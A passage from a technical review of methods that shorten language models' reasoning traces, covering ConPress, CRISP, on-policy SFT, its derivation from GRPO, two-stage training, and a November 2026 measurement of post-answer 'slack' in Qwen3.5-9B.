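| Average | 0.51, −0.6 | 0.66, 0.0 | 0.60, −0.2 |

With ConPress, the models used 48.7%, 33.9% and 40.2% fewer tokens on average. In the same tests, SFT on the shortest ordinary samples saved at most 6%. Both methods use the same loss, so ConPress most likely saves more because it trains on much shorter examples. SFT can evidently shorten a reasoning model's traces a lot without the damage that Arora and Zanette saw.

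Accuracy fell slightly on hard problems, though the average doesn't show it. All nine scores on AMC, OlympiadBench and AIME went down, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The largest drop was Qwen3-4B-Thinking's on AIME 2025, from 72.5% to 70.1%. The actual loss may be larger, because the R1-Distill models' 16,000-token generation limit was low enough to cut off some of the original models' long AIME traces.

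Deng and colleagues say that ConPress has a better trade-off than earlier methods, including reinforcement learning. That holds for the 7-billion-parameter model, where two released models trained by reinforcement learning saved 36% and 45% of the tokens but lost 1.2 and 3.1 points. Neither approach is clearly better with the smallest model, where three reinforcement learning methods saved 46% to 56% of the tokens, more than ConPress did, and lost 0.4 to 1.7 points.

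The savings also carried over to MMLU-STEM, the science and engineering part of MMLU, although the training data contained only math problems. Qwen3-4B-Thinking used 36.6% fewer tokens and lost 0.4 points, while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used 33.1% fewer and lost 1.1 points.

### What the trained model leaves out

One test question was how many divisors 196 has. Before training, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B factored the number, applied the standard formula and got 9. It then listed the divisors, tried dividing by other numbers up to 13, and listed the divisors again. After training, it factored the number, applied the formula and listed the divisors once.

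On harder problems, the model also saves tokens before it reaches an answer. These are R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average reasoning tokens before and after its first correct answer:

| Benchmark | Before the answer: original | Trained | After the answer: original | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 496 | 266 | 374 | 178 |
| MATH-500 | 1,681 | 1,038 | 1,320 | 365 |
| AIME 2025 | 7,791 | 5,480 | 771 | 609 |

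On MATH-500, 60% of ConPress's reduction in trace length came from text after the first correct answer, while on AIME 93% came from the search for the answer. Chain of Draft had hardly shortened this model's AIME traces, so ConPress cuts text that Chain of Draft left in. But cutting the search is riskier than cutting repeated checks of a correct answer.

Training on traces from prompts with more questions saved more tokens. Averaged over MATH-500 and GSM8K, the savings were 35.7% with two questions per prompt, 45.0% with three, and 49.4% with six, though with six, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 1.8 points. With three-question prompts, training only on traces for the first question saved 49.3% and training only on traces for the third saved 37.8%, with similar accuracy. This is further evidence against the idea that the model becomes brief by imitating its earlier answers.

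Before ConPress, Yan and colleagues (2025) built preference data from such responses and used it in reinforcement learning, according to Srivastava and colleagues.

### Training the model to follow an instruction it no longer sees

An instruction to be concise can also supply the short behavior. *CRISP* (2026) uses two copies of the same model. The student gets only the problem $x$ and writes a trace $y$. The teacher gets the problem and an instruction $c$ to solve it concisely. It writes nothing itself but gives its own probabilities for each next token of the student's trace. Training then lowers the loss

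$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\Big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\Big)\right]$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the trace so far, $\theta$ and $\bar\theta$ are the parameters of the student and the teacher, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the student would continue with "Wait" half the time and the teacher only one time in ten. Training then makes "Wait" less probable at that point. Where the two agree, the loss is zero. The method needs no correct answers, because it never checks the student's.

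These are the results for Qwen3-8B with two instructions. The first asks for directness on every problem, and the second adds that the model should keep every necessary step on difficult ones:

| Benchmark | Original accuracy | Direct on every problem | Careful on difficult problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.7% | 95.7%, 57% fewer tokens | 95.7%, 32% fewer |
| AIME 2024 | 76.2% | 72.9%, 33% fewer | 75.0%, 17% fewer |
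| AIME 2025 | 70.4% | 58.8%, 28% fewer | 65.8%, 18% fewer |

According to the paper's text, accuracy stays within about one point on the AIME benchmarks, but the first instruction lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by 11.6 points. The second instruction limited the loss to 4.6 points but gave up nearly half of the reduction in trace length on MATH-500. The instruction's wording therefore still affects the model after the prompt is removed, and a developer can use it to preserve accuracy on hard problems.

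Training can also shorten traces more than the instruction does at first. With the second instruction, the student used 18% fewer tokens on MATH-500 when the teacher remained a copy of the original model. Replacing the teacher with the current student every 50 updates increased the reduction to 32%, because each new teacher already wrote shorter traces than the last. Replacing it after every update made training collapse, with accuracy on MATH-500 falling to 60.8% and the traces getting longer.

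*Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which trains models that handle both images and text, made reasoning efficient by contrasting the probabilities from a "light-thinking" context with those from a heavier-thinking one. Following the light-thinking probabilities alone wasn't enough. The preference losses benefited from a similar contrast.

### Having the model rewrite its own solution

A model can also write freely and shorten the result afterward. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (September 2026), Yin, Zhao and colleagues call their version self-refined concise learning. At each training step, the current model solves a problem, and is then shown its own solution and asked for the "shortest direct, self-contained, correct solution", without failed attempts or phrases like "Wait". It doesn't see the reference solution.

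A rewrite becomes a training example only if it meets several conditions:

- It is shorter than the original solution and ends on its own.
- It contains no phrases of reconsideration, such as "actually" or "double-check".
- Its final answer is correct, and it gives no wrong answer earlier.
- It makes sense without the original and doesn't repeat itself too much.

In a run with Qwen3-8B, 71.75% of 3,200 rewrites passed. They were 83.74% shorter than the originals, which averaged 1,997 tokens. Unlike traces pruned by TokenSkip or step entropy, the rewrites are continuous prose.

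Training combines the SFT loss on these rewrites with Dynamic Co-Evolution (DCE), which trains the model toward the probabilities of a second copy of the current model that sees the reference solution. DCE teaches the model to notice and correct mistakes, but also makes its outputs much longer. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3 models in their non-thinking mode, in which they answer without a long trace. DCE raised Qwen3-8B's average output from 3,922 tokens to 19,046 and its accuracy from 19.5% to 65.8%.

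The rewrites are meant to limit that growth, so their effect shows in a comparison with DCE alone. These are averages over three years of the AIME and one HMMT contest, with 12 attempts per problem:

| Model | DCE alone | DCE and rewrites | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.8%, 19,046 tokens | 66.0%, 17,561 tokens | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.0%, 19,360 tokens | 61.9%, 17,265 tokens | 0.89 |
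| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.3%, 12,600 tokens | 26.9%, 19,504 tokens | 1.55 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62.0%, 8,812 tokens | 63.6%, 8,526 tokens | 0.97 |

The savings are small, and the smallest model wrote 55% more. Even the 8% saving for Qwen3-8B is fragile, because with four of the seven weights tried for the rewriting loss, the model wrote more than with DCE alone. The lengths rise and fall with no clear pattern as the weight increases, so much of the saving may be variation between training runs.

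The trained model also did not use far fewer tokens than an ordinary reasoning model. Qwen3-8B in its usual thinking mode, without this training, scored 62.1% with 18,120 tokens.

Rewriting worked better than training the model to stop. When the researchers replaced the rewriting loss with one that raised the probability of ending right after a correct answer, Qwen3-4B scored only 32.7%, although its output fell to 7,169 tokens.

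After training on the rewrites without DCE, Qwen3-8B solved at most 2.4% of the problems, with 1,116 tokens, and Qwen3-4B solved 0.8%. Yin and colleagues conclude that concise rewrites help only alongside training that builds the ability to correct mistakes. Repeated rewriting may also make the examples shorter and shorter, because each accepted rewrite has to be shorter than the current model's solution, and those solutions shrink with training. Checking the answers doesn't prevent this, because problems that the model no longer solves drop out of the rewriting data.

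ConPress avoids that spiral by drawing all its samples from the original model in a single round. Its results are good evidence that a prompt can be more useful for making training examples than for answering questions, since researchers can discard the failures it causes before they train the model. The rewriting experiment gives much weaker support, because its savings are small and depend on a second objective that pushes the model to write more.

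## Training on fresh short samples at every step (2026)

Zhao and colleagues, who also retested TokenSkip and Chain of Draft, proposed on-policy SFT in February 2026. Before each update, they sample from the current model, keep the short correct traces, train on them once and discard them, whereas ConPress sampled only once. The data are called on-policy because they come from the current model, not from an earlier version or another model. With this method, the two R1-Distill models used 79% and 70% fewer tokens, and their average accuracy changed by less than a point.

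### Why a model learns nothing from its unfiltered samples

SFT raises the probability of its examples, so it might seem that a model would change by training on anything it writes. But if no one filters the samples, the updates cancel out on average. Let $\nabla_\theta$ stand for the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. The average update over a model's own samples is then

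$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

The sum at the end is zero because the probabilities of all possible traces always add up to 1, whatever the parameters.

Suppose that at one point in a trace, the model stops 30% of the time and continues with "Wait" 70% of the time. Training on an example that stops there raises the model's score for stopping by 0.7 units, and training on one that continues lowers it by 0.3. The average change per sampled trace is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3, which is zero. If a filter accepts every trace that stops but only half of those that continue, the average becomes 0.21 − 0.105, or 0.105, and the model stops more often.

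So everything the model learns, on average, comes from the filter. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show what it learns. If $C$ is the set of traces that pass, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\mathbf{1}\{y \in C\}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(C \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of the pass rate, the probability that the model writes a trace that passes.

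The cancellation holds only on average. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, describes an experiment in which Qwen3-32B trained on its own unfiltered answers to general requests. It got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The suggested explanation is that any finite batch differs a little from the model's true distribution, so the first updates change the model slightly, and the remaining samples then come from an earlier version of it.

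### What happens as the samples get older

Suppose an earlier version of the model, $\mu$, wrote the samples, and $R(y)$ is 1 for a trace that passes and 0 otherwise. The current model's pass rate is the left side of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, R(y)\right] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\left(1 + \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right) R(y)\right]$$

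*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following work by Qin and Springenberg, proves that SFT on the filtered samples raises the right side. The two sides are equal until training changes the model that wrote the samples. They then diverge, a problem that *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also describes. An accepted trace that has become twice as probable counts for 2 on the left and 1.69 on the right. At ten times its original probability, it counts for 10 and 3.30, so raising the right side becomes a poor substitute for raising the pass rate.

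A fixed dataset also limits how much the model can improve, because a perfect fit to it would reproduce the old model's accepted traces in their old proportions. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that training only on successful samples tends to keep the model close to the one that generated them, which limits its progress until new samples are drawn.

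This may matter even when samples are not very old. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct samples, making more than one update before sampling again. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.6% to 52.3%. Weighting each token by how much its probability had changed since sampling, with a cap on the weights, raised accuracy to 56.1%, compared with 56.3% for GRPO. Without the cap, results were worse than with no weighting.

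### From GRPO to SFT

Zhao and colleagues arrived at their method by removing parts of GRPO. For a group of $G$ traces, and with one update per batch, the GRPO update is

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \left(A_i + \beta\, k_{i,t}\right) \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of trace $i$, and $\beta\, k_{i,t}$ comes from a penalty for moving away from a reference model, called the KL term. They removed the KL term, the division by the standard deviation, and the baseline, which is the group's mean reward. They then set the reward to 1 for a correct trace within a length limit and 0 for any other. The table shows how this changes the weights in a group of eight traces, six of which pass:

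| Update | Weight on each trace that passes | Weight on each trace that fails |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, without the KL term | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| No division by the standard deviation | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| No baseline | 1 | 0 |

The last row is the SFT update on filtered samples, because it leaves out the traces that fail and weights the rest equally.

The KL term is common when a second model judges the answers, because that model becomes unreliable on text unlike its training data. Zhao and colleagues argue that a program checking answers and lengths doesn't have this problem. This is a good reason to expect that the trained model won't exploit the reward. But the KL term also keeps the trained model from changing in ways the reward doesn't measure, and Zhao and colleagues tested only mathematics.

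Dividing by the standard deviation gives large weights to groups in which nearly all the traces have the same reward, although the model can learn little from them. Zhao and colleagues also object that the division can hide the difference between several rewards once they are added together, but this no longer applies to their method, which has only one reward. Removing the division probably does little harm, since Xiong and colleagues found that it had minimal impact on accuracy.

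Subtracting the same baseline from every reward doesn't change the average update, because the gradients of the model's unfiltered samples average to zero. (Using the group mean as the baseline shrinks the update slightly, since the mean includes the trace's own reward.) But a baseline reduces noise. If traces that pass and traces that fail have gradients of similar size, the average squared size of an update at a pass rate of $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$ with a baseline of $p$ and to $p$ without one. Removing the baseline therefore multiplies the average squared size by $1/(1-p)$, which is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and 10 at 90%.

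The noise therefore gets relatively worse as training succeeds. If all eight traces pass, GRPO leaves the model unchanged, but on-policy SFT trains on all eight. When the model always solves a problem within the limit, these updates are only noise. Zhao and colleagues consider the baseline unnecessary for models that already reason well. Their learning rate of 0.0000001, a tenth of the one Xiong and colleagues used, probably also helped limit the noise.

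Once the weights are 0 and 1, GRPO's division of each trace's contribution by its length acts as a second reward for brevity, which can favor short guesses over reliable solutions. The update then raises the average of 1/length, with traces that don't pass counted as 0. A 2,000-token trace that is always correct scores 1/2,000, or 0.0005. A 50-token guess that is correct one time in ten scores 0.1/50, or 0.002, four times as much. Zhao and colleagues instead divide every trace's contribution by the length of the longest accepted trace in the batch, so that all tokens count equally.

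Zhao and colleagues write their final objective as the SFT objective multiplied by the share of samples that pass, which they call a constant. The share is constant during one update, because the samples already exist, but the next samples come from the updated model, so the share rises as the model improves. This matters little in practice, because the share only changes the overall size of the update, and their optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels such changes.

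Dividing by the number of accepted samples separately for each problem would matter more. According to Davis and Recht, training would then raise roughly the logarithm of the pass rate, as *ANCORA* (2026) does on purpose. The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, so the gradient of $p$ would get nine times as much weight at a pass rate of 10% as at 90%. Unlike on-policy SFT, shortest-correct fine-tuning gives hard problems this extra weight, because it uses one example per problem whether the model solved it once in eight tries or every time.

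### Where SFT ends and reinforcement learning begins

After these removals, the method is REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992, with the filter acting as a reward of 0 or 1. Zhao and colleagues point out the connection themselves, though they call their method reward-free.

SFT and reinforcement learning use the same loss and update here, but differ in how often the researchers sample. In ordinary SFT, they sample once and then make many updates, so the model moves toward a fixed target. It becomes reinforcement learning when they sample before every update, because the average update then follows the gradient of the model's own pass rate. Many methods fall between the two. Xiong and colleagues call repeated rejection sampling "arguably the most basic RL algorithm" for this kind of training.

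Ignoring the traces that fail doesn't make a method SFT either. With fresh samples, raising the probability of the traces that pass lowers the probability of the others, so also penalizing failures directly doesn't change the average effect. Le Roux and colleagues show that with old samples, a positive baseline pushes the model away from the version that generated them, so removing the baseline changes what the model learns.

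On-policy SFT is therefore better evidence for a simple form of reinforcement learning than for fine-tuning on a fixed set of short solutions.

### Results with a limit of 3,500 tokens

Zhao and colleagues trained on DeepScaleR, a collection of competition problems and other mathematics, with eight samples per problem and a limit of 3,500 tokens. In testing, the models could write up to 32,768 tokens:

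| Benchmark | 1.5B before | 1.5B after | Token ratio | 7B before | 7B after | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.0%, 2,533 tokens | 86.1%, 696 tokens | 0.27 | 92.5%, 1,701 tokens | 92.6%, 498 tokens | 0.29 |
| MATH-500 | 86.0%, 5,420 tokens | 85.7%, 1,354 tokens | 0.25 | 93.0%, 4,132 tokens | 91.4%, 1,178 tokens | 0.29 |
| AMC 2023 | 73.0%, 9,171 tokens | 73.5%, 1,977 tokens | 0.22 | 88.5%, 6,722 tokens | 87.5%, 1,961 tokens | 0.29 |
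| AIME 2024 | 25.3%, 17,418 tokens | 30.7%, 3,808 tokens | 0.22 | 54.0%, 13,960 tokens | 52.6%, 4,594 tokens | 0.33 |
| AIME 2025 | 26.0%, 16,348 tokens | 23.3%, 3,096 tokens | 0.19 | 38.6%, 14,478 tokens | 40.0%, 4,039 tokens | 0.28 |
| Average | 59.0%, 10,178 tokens | 59.9%, 2,186 tokens | 0.21 | 73.3%, 8,199 tokens | 72.8%, 2,454 tokens | 0.30 |

In the same test, one round of SFT on short samples barely changed the length of the larger model's responses. On-policy SFT also did better than LASER, which had the same average accuracy on the larger model but used more tokens (3,660). ShorterBetter and O1-Pruner have related targets. O1-Pruner rewards a trace for being shorter than a reference model's.

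The clearest loss is on MATH-500, where the larger model's error rate rose by almost a quarter, from 7.0% to 8.6%. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the model made several attempts at each of the 500 problems. Its pass@N on MATH-500 also fell, from 96.2% to 95.0%, so it failed every attempt on six more problems than before. The changes on AIME go in both directions and are small enough to be noise, except perhaps the smaller model's 5.4-point gain on AIME 2024. Average pass@N was unchanged for the smaller model and rose by about a point for the larger one.

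On the 2025 AIME, the larger model wrote 4,039 tokens on average, more than any trace it had trained on, so the training length limit did not cap its output.

More surprisingly, both models also shortened traces already within the limit. The larger one averaged 1,701 tokens on GSM8K before training and 498 after, although the reward is the same for both lengths. One likely reason is that repeated doubts and checks often push traces on harder problems over the limit, so the models learn to make fewer of them, and do so on easy problems too. In support of this, the predictions of the original and trained models differed strongly at words like "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". The trained model also tended to write "we" where the original wrote "I".

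### Fresh samples against seven refreshes

To test whether fresh samples matter, Zhao and colleagues trained the larger model with the same filter but generated new samples only once every 50 steps. They trained on each set of samples for one pass and did this seven times, for a total of 350 steps. On MATH-500, this model's traces became only modestly shorter and its accuracy fell substantially. With fresh samples at every step, length fell quickly and accuracy held.

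This is the most useful experiment in the paper, because the two runs share a model, a filter and a loss. The theory predicts the smaller saving, since old samples limit the model's progress. The loss of accuracy is harder to explain, because every example was a correct solution that the model had written fewer than 50 steps earlier. The drift that Thinking Machines described could be the cause. But the comparison covers only one model and one benchmark, and Zhao and colleagues report curves without exact scores.

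The paper concludes that on-policy data is the main reason both its method and reinforcement learning work, but this is too strong as a general rule for shortening. ConPress shortened the same model's traces by a third with a single round of SFT and no average loss of accuracy, so very short examples seem able to compensate for having been sampled before training. Still, on-policy SFT cut trace length by about twice as much.

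### What keeps training stable

The sampling temperature has to be 1.0. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most probable tokens, and the samples follow the model's own probabilities only at 1.0. At 0.3 and 0.6, the traces became far too short and accuracy fell, in some cases collapsing. At 1.2 and 1.5, the loss kept rising.

This follows from the zero-gradient argument. Suppose the model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%. At a temperature of 0.3, it picks the more likely token 79% of the time. Training on these samples moves the model's probability for that token toward 79%, even without a filter. Once it reaches 79%, sampling at the same temperature would pick that token 99% of the time, so each round makes the model more certain of whatever it already preferred.

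Zhao and colleagues don't fully meet their own condition, because they sampled with a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least probable tokens, together about 5% of the probability. Training therefore makes rare continuations rarer regardless of the filter. Since lower temperatures shortened the traces too much, this cutoff may have contributed to the savings, and a run without it would show by how much.

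When Zhao and colleagues divided each trace by its own length, accuracy and length both fell almost to zero after about 250 steps, much as one would expect if short guesses score best. Dividing by the longest trace prevented this. Other settings mattered less. Using more samples per problem gave shorter traces at the same accuracy, and lowering the limit to 3,000 tokens sped up training but slightly reduced accuracy. A limit of 4,000 did no better than 3,500.

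### The cost of training, compared with ThinkPrune

ThinkPrune is a reinforcement learning method that uses the same 0-or-1 reward but trains with GRPO. In Zhao and colleagues' test, it was less accurate and saved fewer tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 69.7% with 4,188 tokens, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 56.8% with 2,806.

On-policy SFT also trained faster and used less memory than ThinkPrune. The smaller model's output length settled after about 300 steps, compared with 500 for ThinkPrune, and each step took about half the time and memory. Total training time was therefore about 30% of ThinkPrune's. The method keeps no reference model in memory and computes updates only for the traces that pass.

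Zhao and colleagues think ThinkPrune does worse than On-policy SFT because its normalization penalizes correct traces that run slightly over the limit. In a group where the other seven traces pass, such a trace gets a weight of −2.65. But the negative sign comes from subtracting a baseline, which doesn't change the average update when samples are fresh. On-policy SFT also makes over-length traces less probable, though indirectly. Its advantage must have another source, such as the division by each trace's own length or by the standard deviation. The comparison changes several things at once, so the source can't be identified from it.

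Sampling at every step still takes a lot of compute. If each step used 64 problems, 300 steps would need 153,600 traces, or up to 540 million tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model saves 2,954 tokens per MATH-500 problem, so it would have to answer up to about 180,000 such problems to offset the sampling, compared with at most about 150,000 for DPO.

### Shortest-correct SFT as a first stage

Developers don't have to choose between one round of SFT and reinforcement learning. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), released in January, combines them. The researchers sampled eight solutions to each of 13,000 DeepScaleR problems and fine-tuned the model on the shortest correct ones. They then used GRPO with a penalty for text after the first correct answer:

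$$R(y) = R_C(y) - \frac{L(y) - L(y_{\text{first}})}{L(y)}$$

Here $R_C$ rewards a correct answer in the right format, $L(y)$ is the length of the trace, and $L(y_{\text{first}})$ is its length up to the first correct answer. The penalty applies only if the final answer is correct. A 1,000-token trace that first reaches the answer after 600 tokens loses 0.4. The penalty is the fraction of the trace that comes after the first correct answer, or one minus Chen and colleagues' outcome efficiency. It therefore doesn't discourage a long search for the answer or the correction of a mistake.

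A second version replaced the first stage with a simpler edit. It removed the summary that the model writes between its reasoning and its final answer. These are averages for Qwen3-8B over seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming, common sense and long documents:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens | Token ratio | AUC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 8,295 | 1.00 | 71.6 |
| SFT on the shortest correct | 69.7% | 7,536 | 0.91 | 74.0 |
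| SFT without summaries | 70.1% | 7,475 | 0.90 | 74.7 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 68.8% | 6,303 | 0.76 | 73.2 |
| Shortest-correct SFT, then reinforcement learning | 69.0% | 6,344 | 0.76 | 75.5 |
| SFT without summaries, then reinforcement learning | 68.7% | 5,918 | 0.71 | 76.6 |

Shortest-correct SFT reduced token use by 9% on its own, but adding it before reinforcement learning made almost no difference to accuracy or average length. Removing the summaries first reduced token use by 6% compared with reinforcement learning alone, with almost the same accuracy.

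The paper nevertheless calls SFT crucial, on the basis of the AUC score. This score counts only correct answers under a token threshold, averaged over all thresholds up to the original model's mean length. A higher score could mean that SFT mainly shortened traces that were already fairly short, as it may have done in Chen and colleagues' first run. By the paper's definition, the score also can't be higher than accuracy, yet the original model has a score of 71.6 and an accuracy of 69.9%. On LiveCodeBench, its score is 94.3 and its accuracy is 73.1%. The researchers must have calculated something other than what they describe, so the score is weak evidence that the first stage helps.

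The averages also don't show that accuracy fell on hard problems. On the 2025 AIME, with 64 attempts per problem, Qwen3-8B scored 68.5% before training, 66.1% after shortest-correct SFT and 63.9% after both stages. On MATH-500, accuracy rose slightly, from 93.6% to 94.0%, while the token count fell by 36%.

Qwen3-32B changed the most of the four models tested, using 41% fewer tokens after both stages and losing 2.7 points of accuracy. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used 18% fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. The researchers conclude that larger models benefit more, but Qwen3-32B was also the only model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning instead of by imitating a larger model. This reduction is some evidence that long traces learned through reinforcement learning aren't especially hard to shorten, at least when the shortening method also includes reinforcement learning.

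## A measurement of what shortening removes and loses (November 2026)

Most tests of shortest-correct fine-tuning used a few hundred problems and models from 2024 or early 2025. In November 2026, Lorup tested it on Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model from 2026, with 8,983 problems not used in training. The trained model, Concise-9B, used 34% fewer tokens and lost 0.2 points of accuracy. Lorup found that most of the savings came from text the original model wrote after its answer had stopped changing.

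### Two rounds of training

The training problems came from MATH, GSM8K, MMLU and the part of GPQA outside the Diamond subset. Each of the two rounds used 3,000 of them:

1. The current model wrote four solutions to each problem, with a generation limit of 8,000 tokens. It then read parts of all four and worked out the answer again, twice.
2. Lorup kept the two shortest solutions that were correct and had ended before the limit. Some of the reworked answers also went into the training data, mostly for problems on which the four solutions disagreed or the majority was wrong.
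3. The model trained on these examples once, by SFT.

The second round sampled from the model trained in the first. The two rounds produced 4,230 and 4,690 examples, which averaged about 3,500 and 3,200 tokens. Reworked answers made up 9% of the examples and added correct solutions to problems the model tends to get wrong, which selection by length alone would mostly leave out. There was no run without reworked answers, so their effect is unknown.

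Each round of training took about an hour on one B200 processor. The sampling produced at most about 290 million tokens. Concise-9B saves about 4,000 tokens per problem, so it would offset the sampling after answering at most 72,000 problems. The earlier estimate for DPO was higher, at 85,000 to 150,000 problems, mainly because Qwen3.5-9B writes so much that there is more to save.

Lorup developed the recipe on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, and fixed every setting before applying it to the larger one, so the Concise-9B results were not selected as the best of many versions.

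### Accuracy on new problems

Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of 32,000 reasoning tokens. If a trace reached the limit, the system closed the reasoning and had the model state an answer, so a truncated trace could still count as correct.

| Problem set | Problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard set | 1,276 | 73.2% | 72.9% | 16,900 | 11,700 | 0.69 |
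| – contest mathematics | 279 | 68.1% | 69.2% | 26,900 | 21,400 | 0.80 |
| – hard MATH problems | 397 | 98.2% | 97.0% | 11,800 | 7,600 | 0.64 |
| – SuperGPQA | 600 | 59.0% | 58.7% | 15,600 | 9,800 | 0.63 |
| Confirmation set | 2,275 | 85.5% | 85.5% | 11,500 | 7,700 | 0.67 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5,432 | 82.9% | 82.6% | 10,300 | 6,600 | 0.64 |
| All | 8,983 | 82.2% | 82.0% | 11,600 | 7,600 | 0.66 |

SuperGPQA contains graduate-level questions from many disciplines. The confirmation set mixes mathematics, science, logic, programming and general questions.

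Most earlier papers found no clear loss of accuracy, but their tests may have been too small to detect one. This test is large enough to show that a loss of a full point is unlikely, since the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from −0.77 to +0.36 points. However, 60% of the problems come from MMLU-Pro, so the overall figure mostly reflects performance on multiple-choice questions of that kind.

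Lorup also ran a smaller test of 498 problems with eight attempts each and a limit of 64,000 tokens. The token ratio was 0.61, and the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts barely rose, from 91.9% to 92.0%.

### Finding where the answer stops changing

Chen and colleagues had counted the tokens after the first correct answer in the text. But a model may be able to give the answer long before writing it down. Lorup looked for that earlier point by prompting the model for an answer partway through its reasoning. After every 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the system closed a copy of the trace, added the words "The final answer is" and recorded what the model wrote next. The original trace continued unchanged.

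Here is an invented trace of 12,000 tokens:

| Tokens of reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | 12 |
| 4,096 | 12 |
| 6,144 | 12 |
| 8,192 | 18 |
| 10,240 | 18 |
| 12,000 (the model stops by itself) | 18 |

The answer settles at 8,192 tokens, the first point from which every forced answer matches the final one. Lorup calls the remaining 3,808 tokens, or 32% of the trace, slack.

The test tends to underestimate slack. In the example, the answer could have changed to 18 just after 6,144 tokens, but the next check is at 8,192. Traces of fewer than about 3,000 tokens have no checks, so they count as having no slack.

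These are the average numbers of reasoning tokens before and after the answer settles:

| Problem set and model | Before | After | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard set, Qwen3.5-9B | 7,379 | 8,677 | 54% |
| Hard set, Concise-9B | 6,349 | 4,403 | 41% |
| Confirmation set, Qwen3.5-9B | 3,880 | 6,849 | 64% |
| Confirmation set, Concise-9B | 3,521 | 3,293 | 48% |

Slack also occurs on problems the model gets wrong. When Qwen3.5-9B finished with a wrong answer, 59% of its reasoning came after it had settled on that answer, which means much of its checking failed to find the mistake.

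*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also used forced answers, on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the forced answers usually matched the final ones from the start of the reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, the match rate started at about chance and rose gradually. Slack therefore appears in much larger models too, with more of it on easy questions.

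A settled answer may not be one the model has decided on. On a multiple-choice question, an early guess can match the final answer by luck, or the model may just be about to mention an answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained probes (small classifiers) to read Qwen3.5-4B's internal state just before it named a wrong candidate in a puzzle. The probes identified that candidate 97% of the time but the final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. The final answer was much easier to read in a different setup, with Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. Forcing answers is a different technique from probing, and Lorup counts an answer as settled only if all later forced answers match it, which should exclude most passing candidates.

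### Where the savings came from

Over the hard and confirmation sets together, Concise-9B used 4,414 fewer reasoning tokens per trace. Of these, 3,814 (86%) had come after the answer settled. The share was 81% on the hard set and 91% on the confirmation set.

This seems to conflict with the results for ConPress, which had shortened AIME traces mostly by cutting text before the first correct answer. But Deng and colleagues looked for the answer in the text, which gives very different results. Lorup also used a text-based measure, locating phrases such as "the answer is" after which the stated answer never changed. By that measure, the reasoning after the answer fell from 1,176 tokens to 437, which accounts for only about 17% of the total savings. So most of what the training removed came after the model could have given its answer but before it had stated it. The same may be true of some of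 the search that ConPress removed.

Concise-9B also reached its answers sooner, with 12% less reasoning before the answer settled. This wasn't just the result of stopping earlier. On the hard set, Concise-9B solved 930 problems, but when Lorup took the original model's answers at the lengths where Concise-9B had stopped, only 866 were correct.

Part of that 64-problem gap arises because a model does better when it finishes by itself than when it is interrupted. To estimate this part, Lorup repeated the comparison with new samples from the original model in place of Concise-9B. The new samples beat the interrupted answers by an average of 19 problems, which leaves about 45 that Concise-9B solved with less reasoning than the original model needed.

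### Why a stopping rule loses accuracy

If more than half of a trace is slack, stopping the model once its answer settles would remove that slack without any training, but no one can tell when the answer has settled until the trace is complete. In the invented example, the first three forced answers are all 12, so a rule that stops after three matching answers would stop at 6,144 tokens and return 12, which is wrong.

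Lorup tested such rules on Qwen3.5-9B and compared them with training:

| Method | Hard set: token ratio | Accuracy change (points) | Confirmation set: token ratio | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
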